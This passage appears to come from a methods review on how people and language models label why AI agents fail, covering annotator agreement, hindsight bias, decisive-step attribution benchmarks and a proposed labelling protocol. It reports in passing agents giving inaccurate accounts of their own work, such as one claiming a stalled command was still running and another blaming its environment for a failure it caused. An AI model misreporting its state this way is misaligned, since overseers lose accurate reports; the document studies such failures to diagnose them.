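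This figure is for the categories, and three people reached it after four rounds of revision. Fei and colleagues do not give the first-round figure, which would better indicate what a new team could expect. They also do not mention drawing a fresh sample for each round, so by the end the experts may have been relabelling runs they had already discussed. The sample of 50 runs is also small for 45 patterns. When a model later labelled all 800 runs, four of the patterns each appeared in fewer than 2% of them, so the sample probably contained no more than one example of each.

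Agreement also varied by type of failure. Failures that leave evidence in a file, such as a report that contradicts the agent's own code, were easier to settle than those that require judging the agent's thinking. Fei and colleagues therefore treat their "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability" patterns as less certain, but they publish no agreement figures for the separate groups.

Web agents rarely leave code behind, so the figure of 0.85 does not carry over directly, but the unevenness probably does. Labelers can see in a screenshot that an agent set a filter to 200 dollars when the user asked for 150, but they have to interpret whether an agent stopped because it thought it had finished or because it didn't know what else to try.

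*ATBench* (2026) measured this kind of difference on safety failures. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs, and their labels matched the benchmark's final ones 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, 84.7% for the type of harm, and 67.3% for the failure mode, meaning how the agent went wrong. The same people read the same runs, so the lower figure reflects how closely the failure-mode categories resemble one another.

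### Hindsight

An annotator who knows that a run failed looks for something to blame, and can mistake an odd but harmless step for the cause. *AgentRx* gives an example from a dataset by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who had blamed step 3 of a run, where the browsing agent could not open some documents. But the agents recovered by switching to one that handles files. The run became unrecoverable only at step 33, when that agent tried to open a file at a path that didn't exist. A developer relying on the original label might improve web access instead of adding a check on file names.

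Hindsight is hard to avoid because errors often stay hidden for many steps. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, had people label 619 failures by six agents working on long tasks across desktop and web applications. The median delay between the root cause and its first visible sign was 17 steps. Of the 602 errors that became visible, 361 did so only at the final step. An annotator therefore has to read backwards, already knowing things the agent did not know when it acted.

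Finding the step where a run went wrong is easier when there is a reference to check against. Hu and colleagues' tasks come with the correct value at every stage, so they can find where a run first departed from those values. For coding agents, *CodeTracer* (2026) has the annotator start from the output of a failed test and trace each problem back to the step that caused it. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, and their kappa for the decisive step was 0.73. Chance agreement is low because a run has many steps, so they must have picked different steps in roughly a quarter of the runs. Agreement would probably be lower for tasks on live websites, which have neither reference values nor failed tests.

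### Stated reasons and default categories

An agent's explanation of its own failure can be wrong. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, an image-processing model hung, and the agent wrote that something was "deeply wrong with the CUDA environment", the software that runs programs on the graphics chip. It switched to a weaker model and got a worse result. The real cause, which the agent identified elsewhere in the log, was that processes it had killed were still occupying the chip. An annotator who believed the first explanation would have recorded an external failure. A web agent that sends a site malformed requests and then reports that the site is down would mislead an annotator in the same way.

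One way to avoid guessing at an agent's motives is to define categories by what an observer can see, as Chen and colleagues do in EgoUseBench. But this loses information. The linking category, for example, includes both an agent that chooses the wrong tortillas and one that aims for the right packet but selects the one next to it, because both have selected an item that conflicts with the request.

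Default categories do more damage because they record missing evidence as a finding. The clearest case is Zhang, Pei and Papadakis's rule, which counts failures without a note as grounding problems. Defaults can also inflate agreement between annotators. If a rule assigns 40 of 100 runs to a default category and two annotators agree on 42 of the other 60, their overall agreement is 82%, but only 70% on the runs that required a decision. Xue and colleagues' "Others" category is safer because it does not name a cause, and so is the "inconclusive" option in *AgentRx*'s checklist, which requires a written description of the failure.

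### Agreement on success and on its causes

Hu and colleagues' ten annotators marked whether each run succeeded and, if it failed, the root-cause step, the first visible sign of the error and the error type. For three of the six agents, a second person independently labelled 30% of the runs. Yet the published agreement covers only whether the run succeeded:

| Agent | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
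|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | 81% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | 53% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | 90% |

The last column gives $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the kappa formula. OpenCUA's 98.6% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because annotators could agree about 90% of the time by chance when an agent nearly always fails. The three agents are also the weakest of the six on Hu and colleagues' other tests. Failures by the stronger agents, such as GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, might be harder to judge.

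Two of the examples show why agreement on the error type matters. In one, an agent tried to type a post into a web page, but the text box was not active, so the words went into the browser's search bar. This was labeled a grounding failure. In the other, an agent tried to type a command into a terminal and nothing arrived, but the agent claimed the command was still running and waited 96 times. This was labeled a misreading of the computer's state. Both runs began with typing that did not reach its target, and a second annotator could reasonably have labeled both as interaction errors. Hu and colleagues attribute 19.1% of root causes to execution, and that share depends on how annotators settle cases like these.

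Much of *CUA-Recovery* takes place in web applications, so it is closer to web browsing than the research or coding studies are. Its kappas support the reliability of the success labels on browser tasks, but not of a breakdown of causes.

Studies of web agents have the same gap. Xue and colleagues had at least two people judge whether each run succeeded, with a third to settle conflicts, but do not say how many people sorted the errors or how often they agreed. Akkil and colleagues report 95.9% agreement and Lù and colleagues 89.3%, but both figures are for whether a run succeeded. Gan and colleagues labeled the causes of failures but published no agreement figure. Their second reviewer saw the ambiguous runs, so a figure based on those would understate agreement on the rest.

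High agreement on whether an agent succeeded is weak evidence that annotators would agree on why it failed. Annotators judge success by comparing the result with the instruction, but to judge a cause they have to decide what the agent should have done and what would have happened if it had. In a related comparison, Rosset and colleagues found that their automatic verifier and human annotators agreed less about how well the agent had carried out the task than about whether it had succeeded, in all three test settings.

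The studies with agreement figures can be set side by side:

| Study | Agents | What two or more people labelled | Agreement concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRx* | Mixed, some browsing | 30 runs | Category | Kappa 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Fei and colleagues | Research | 50 runs | Category | Kappa 0.85, fifth round |
| *ATBench* | Mixed, safety failures | 50 runs | Category, against final labels | 67.3% for failure mode |
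| *CodeTracer* | Coding | 15% of runs | Step | Kappa 0.73 |
| Hu and colleagues | Desktop and web applications | 30% of runs by three agents | Success | Kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |

*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels on coding agents' runs. Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed the whole run and decided every label. The two may have agreed because they both accepted the same draft, and kappa corrects only for agreement by chance.

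### A labelling protocol

A team that wants to know how many of its agent's failures are reasoning errors and how many are interaction errors could proceed as follows:

1. Write the categories using a pilot set of about 30 failures, then fix the definitions and leave those runs out of the final count. This prevents the same runs from shaping the categories and testing them.
2. Draw the remaining failures at random from all websites and agents under study, and publish the number. For a category with a share near 30%, about 80 failures give a margin of 10 percentage points and about 320 give a margin of 5. This deals with small and convenient samples.
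3. Have two people label every run separately, without seeing each other's labels or a model's draft. If that costs too much, have the second person label a random subset that includes every agent. This exposes the habits of a single annotator.
4. Show each run from the beginning, one step at a time, with the outcome hidden and some successful runs mixed in. Annotators mark each error as they reach it, and only afterwards see the ending and apply the first-consequential-error rule. This limits hindsight, and the successful runs show which "errors" are often harmless.
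5. For each label, record the agent's stated intention, the action and the change on the page. Flag any label that rests only on the agent's own explanation. This limits trust in stated reasons.
6. Include an "undetermined" category, and never use a named cause as the default. Publish the range that results from assigning all the undetermined runs to one cause or the other.
7. Calculate agreement before the annotators discuss their differences, separately for success, step and category, and publish the full table of their choices. A third person can then settle the disagreements.

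Most of the effort in hand labeling goes into reading the runs. *AgentRx*'s annotators needed an average of 24 minutes for each Magentic-One run, so in 160 hours one annotator could label 400 failures, or two could each label the same 200. For a category with a 30% share, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points with 400 failures and 6.3 with 200. Two annotators are the better use of the time, because checking whether they choose the same labels matters more than the loss of about two points in precision.

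## Labelling failures with language models

Labelling 100 failures takes a person about 40 hours, but a language model can do it for a few dollars. *AgentRx* reports a cost of 5 cents a run for a plain prompt to GPT-5 and 18 cents for the cheaper version of its own labeller. The labeller first writes rules the run should obey, then looks for violations.

An automatic labeller receives the task, the trajectory, the category definitions and sometimes the correct answer. It decides up to three things: whether the run failed, which category the failure belongs to, and which step was decisive. For the hotel run in which the heart stayed empty after a click, it might return "failed, interaction error, step 9" and quote the record as evidence. Accuracy should be reported separately for the category and the step, because the labeller can get one right and the other wrong.

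### Four categories for WebArena-Lite

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label failed runs on WebArena-Lite. Their analyser has three stages:

1. It takes the benchmark's verdict on whether the run failed and summarises what the agent did and did not achieve.
2. It assigns one of four categories by applying rules in a fixed order.
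3. It compares the run with successful ones and names the first step where the agent's choice departs from theirs. If the agent got into a loop, it names the step where the loop began.

The first stage uses the benchmark's results without checking them, so a correct run that the evaluator rejects still gets a failure label. Gan and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's recorded failures on the same benchmark and found that 10% were actually successes.

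| Category | Rule, in order of priority | Two-question test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong termination | The agent ends the run, and the benchmark rejects its answer | Usually a reasoning error |
| Stuck midway | The agent repeats an action or a short sequence | Undetermined |
| No reasonable attempt | The agent reaches the right page but does not try to finish, or goes wrong at once by quitting or clicking something irrelevant | Usually a reasoning error |
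| Others | None of the above | Undetermined |

The rules overlap. An agent that quits immediately with a wrong answer fits both the first and third rules, and the first takes priority. An agent that loops for twenty steps and then guesses also counts as a wrong termination.

In one example, the agent has to find where "The Chair" was filmed in Pennsylvania. At step 3 it wrongly opens the page of a 2007 film with that name, and the analyser identifies that step. This is a reasoning error, because the agent chose a similar but wrong item, but none of the four categories describes it, so the step is more informative here than the category.

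Wang and colleagues publish their breakdown as percentages of all runs. The figures in brackets convert them to failure shares:

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro with subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck midway | 45.1% (57%) | 48.4% (64%) | 39.9% (59%) |
| Wrong termination | 11.0% (14%) | 9.5% (13%) | 12.0% (18%) |
| No reasonable attempt | 12.2% (16%) | 6.3% (8%) | 7.0% (10%) |
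| Others | 10.4% (13%) | 11.1% (15%) | 8.9% (13%) |

In the last column, the agent checks its progress against a list of subgoals as it works. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in stuck runs to these checks. But the percentages are consistent with totals of 164, 126 and 158 runs, so the middle column seems to leave out 39 of the benchmark's 165 tasks. With samples of this size, the fall could also be due to chance ($p \approx 0.15$).

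Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, with rewards for reaching subgoals. About 21% of its runs got stuck, compared with about 33% after ordinary fine-tuning. (Elsewhere they report 42% to 49% for the fine-tuned model, which would be consistent if that were a share of failures rather than of all runs, since $0.33/0.69 \approx 0.48$.) Wrong terminations rose to about 31% of runs, more than half of its failures. They see this as progress, because the agent now gets to the end of the task. They also attribute the rise to the model that judged success, which mainly checked whether the agent had reached the right final page and often missed errors in the answer.

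To test the categories, they compared the analyser's labels with human labels on 40 runs, ten per category. The two agreed on all ten stuck runs, all ten wrong terminations, eight of the ten runs with no reasonable attempt and nine of the other ten. That gives a kappa of 0.90, although the Wilson interval for agreement on 37 of 40 is 80% to 97%. The test did not cover the decisive step.

High agreement is unsurprising when the rules describe visible behaviour. Wang and colleagues conclude from the breakdown that stuck agents plan badly, but high agreement doesn't support this, because loops can have other causes, such as the misplaced clicks in *WebFovea*.

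### Finding the decisive step

The usual test for locating the decisive step is Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025 with their definition of a decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents: 126 of at most ten steps, and 58 longer ones by Magentic-One. In their tests, GPT-4o read the whole run at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error. The best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in 14.2%.

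Newer labellers do much better. The table shows how often each one named exactly the right step:

| Labeller | Source | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole run at once | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.1, one step at a time | *Diagnosing with Insights* | 25.4% | 24.1% |
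| AgentScope with DeepSeek-V3.2 | *Diagnosing with Insights* | 36.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages are consistent only with totals of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the two Claude models differ by just one run on the long runs.

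Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models contain information about the decisive step that their answers leave out. They trained a simple classifier to identify the step from a model's internal activations. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier was right on 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Unlike the prompted model, the classifier learned from labelled runs, so part of its advantage may come from patterns in the dataset, such as where in a run errors tend to occur.

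AgentScope, the labeller in *Diagnosing with Insights*, breaks the job into smaller questions. It first records the purpose, action and result of every step. It then checks separately for each of ten failure types, and finally chooses the candidate that best explains the outcome. The ten types fall into three groups:

- Reasoning failures are using the wrong context, overlooking relevant information, lacking essential information, and not following instructions.
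- Control-flow failures are stopping too early, continuing too long, and looping.
- Action failures are choosing an action that contradicts the stated reasoning, calling a tool incorrectly, and hitting an error during execution.

These groups match the two-question test more closely than most schemes do. Stopping too early or too late is usually a stopping error, and the action failures are mostly interaction errors if the intended step was right and the website did not cause the failure.

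Who&When has no category labels, so AgentScope's developers built a second dataset. They took successful runs, some of them on WebArena tasks, and injected one known fault into each, for a total of 303 failures spread roughly evenly over the ten types. The table below shows their results alongside those of *AgentRx*, which used GPT-5:

| Runs | Labeller | Right step | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|
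| Injected faults | Plain GPT-5.1 prompt | 3.6% | 18.2% |
| Injected faults | AgentScope with GPT-5.1 | 31.4% | 45.9% |
| Magentic-One | Plain GPT-5 prompt | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Magentic-One | *AgentRx*, best settings | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Cloud-service faults | Plain GPT-5 prompt | 80.2% | 58.7% |
| Cloud-service faults | *AgentRx*, best settings | 82.5% | 65.9% |

The step is easy to find in the cloud-service runs because half of them have three steps or fewer. On the other two sets, labellers got the category right more often than the step. AgentScope must have named the right category but the wrong step in at least 14% of its runs. Its category score may also be inflated, because the formula counts a run as correct if any of the predicted categories matches. No single setting of *AgentRx* achieved both its best step score and its best category score.

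Exact match is a strict standard, since a developer may only need to know roughly where to look. But allowing some tolerance makes short runs too easy. AgentScope's highest score on Who&When, 77.8%, counts any answer within three steps of the right one as correct. By that standard, a labeller that always named the middle step of a nine-step run would be correct for seven of the nine possible error locations, or 78%.

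Some apparent labelling mistakes result from different rules for choosing which error to label. Who&When generally marks the first error, while AgentScope looks for the one with the greatest effect on the outcome. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope often chose a later step in the same chain of events, such as submitting the wrong answer.

Yeh and colleagues avoid both categories and labelled failures by learning only from about 100 successful runs. Their method represents each step as a vector $h_t$ taken from inside a language model, and a small network learns how these vectors change over a successful run. In a failed run, the network produces the vector it would expect, $\hat{h}_t$, and each step gets an anomaly score:

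$$e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2.$$

The method flags a step if its score is higher than 80% of the scores in a held-out set of successful runs. On 88 failed runs by a tool-using agent, 44% of the flagged steps were real errors, and the method found 48% of the errors. The figures for GPT-5 were 22% and 18%. Much of the gain comes from learning what is normal, because two standard anomaly detectors that looked at each step in isolation did nearly as well. Their F1, which combines the two percentages, was 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the new method.

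On Who&When, the three most anomalous steps included the labelled step in 45% of runs, against 27.5% for GPT-5's answers. The 45% is close to chance, since one random step was right 13.7% of the time and three would be right about 41% of the time. But the method's full ranking of the steps was clearly better than chance, and the method takes about a second per run, compared with 38 seconds for GPT-5. It can direct a person to unusual steps, but it can't separate reasoning errors from interaction errors.

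### Several labels for 125 WebArena failures

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 500 failed runs, 125 of them from WebArena. The reviewers could give a run several labels or none and had to support each label with quotations from the record.

| Label | What it requires | WebArena runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved exit | The agent submits, gives up or hands over while a specific problem remains | 51 |
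| Repeated unsuccessful repair | At least two attempts to fix a problem that persists | 18 |
| Unincorporated feedback | At least two repeats of a behaviour after explicit feedback against it | 9 |
| Repeated tool misuse | At least two invalid commands that the tool rejects | 9 |
| Partial progress | A successful correction while another requirement remains unmet | 4 |
| Unassessable | Too little evidence to judge | 13 |

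An agent that tries three times to repair a form and then submits it unfinished gets two labels here. Under Wang and colleagues' rules it would get only one, "wrong termination", and the breakdown would not include the failed repairs.

Many failures fit none of the five labels. The label counts add up to 91, so between 51 and 91 runs have at least one label. The reviewers could assess 112 runs, so 21 to 61 of those had only problems that the labels don't cover.

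The reviewers also recorded whether the agent recovered from each problem. Across all four benchmarks in the review, agents recovered from 16 of 23 episodes of repeated tool misuse, but from only 11 of 119 repeated repairs. Rejected commands are easy for a labeller to find because they leave clear error messages, but most were not the reason the run failed. A labeller that must choose one cause could easily overcount them.

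A second agent re-examined 14 cases, and Huang and colleagues checked all 1,128 quotations against the original records. These checks give good reason to believe that the reviewers did not invent their evidence, but they don't show that the reviewers interpreted it correctly. Showing that would require comparing the reviewers' labels with people's labels.

### Errors that do not average out

Zhang, Yin and colleagues argue that automatic labels are more useful in bulk than one at a time. GPT-4o was often wrong about individual Magentic-One runs, but with all three methods it correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most common cause of failure.

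This works only if the mistakes roughly cancel, but a labeller can make the same mistake every time. In *AgentRx*'s human labels for customer-service tasks, "underspecified intent" was the most common category, with 13 of 39 failures. The automatic labeller got none of them right when given both the category checklist and the list of violations. With the checklist alone, it used the category for failing to follow instructions as a catch-all.

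Labellers can also mistake a later symptom for the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the agent in charge wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned its next steps on that basis. The labeller blamed a safety block at step 51, and so classified an agent's error as an external failure. It had the opposite problem in a cloud-service run, where the real cause was a faulty endpoint but most of the violations it had collected were about how the agent had called the tool.

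A text-only record hides some interaction errors. AgentScope checks whether each action matches the purpose of the step before it, which can catch an agent that writes 150 dollars but enters 200. But if the agent clicks on a pair of coordinates, the text doesn't show whether the click hit the price slider or the box beside it. Missing screenshots also hide successes, as in Dong, Ma and colleagues' audit.

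A labeller is fairly consistent as long as the model stays the same. When *AgentRx* repeated each test three times, accuracy usually varied by a few percentage points. Changing the model can affect accuracy much more. With the same step-by-step prompt on AgentScope's injected faults, DeepSeek-V3.2 found the right step in 17.8% of runs, GPT-4o in 8.9% and GPT-5.1 in 1.3%. A team that changes its labeller between two versions of an agent could therefore mistake a difference between labellers for a change in the agent. Using several models together may not help if they miss the same errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that combining automated readers does not by itself make their labels reliable.

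The same work reports a kappa of 0.76 between human category labels and the best of four automatic judges. The value of such a figure depends on how reliable the human labels are. Who&When's annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. If 20% of runs have two steps that could equally well be labelled as the error, even a perfect labeller would match the human choice only $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90\%$ of the time. If the share is nearer a half, as Ma and colleagues' re-examination of 29 labels suggests, the match rate would be at most about 76%. Current models score around 40% or less on long runs, so disputed labels explain only some of the mismatches. Injected faults avoid this ambiguity, but they may be easier to recognise than errors that arise naturally.

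A biased labeller can still give a usable breakdown if its users measure the bias. The calculation that turned a true share of 15% into a reported 19% for a human annotator also works in reverse. If the labeller recognises a share $r$ of the real interaction errors and wrongly gives that label to a share $f$ of the other failures, a reported share $q$ implies a true share of

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

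Estimating $r$ and $f$ requires a sample that people have labelled carefully, preferably from the same agent and harness. The sample can't be too small, because the result is sensitive to both numbers. The annotator had an $r$ of 0.7 and an $f$ of 0.1. If $f$ were 0.15 instead, the same 19% would imply a true share of only 7%.
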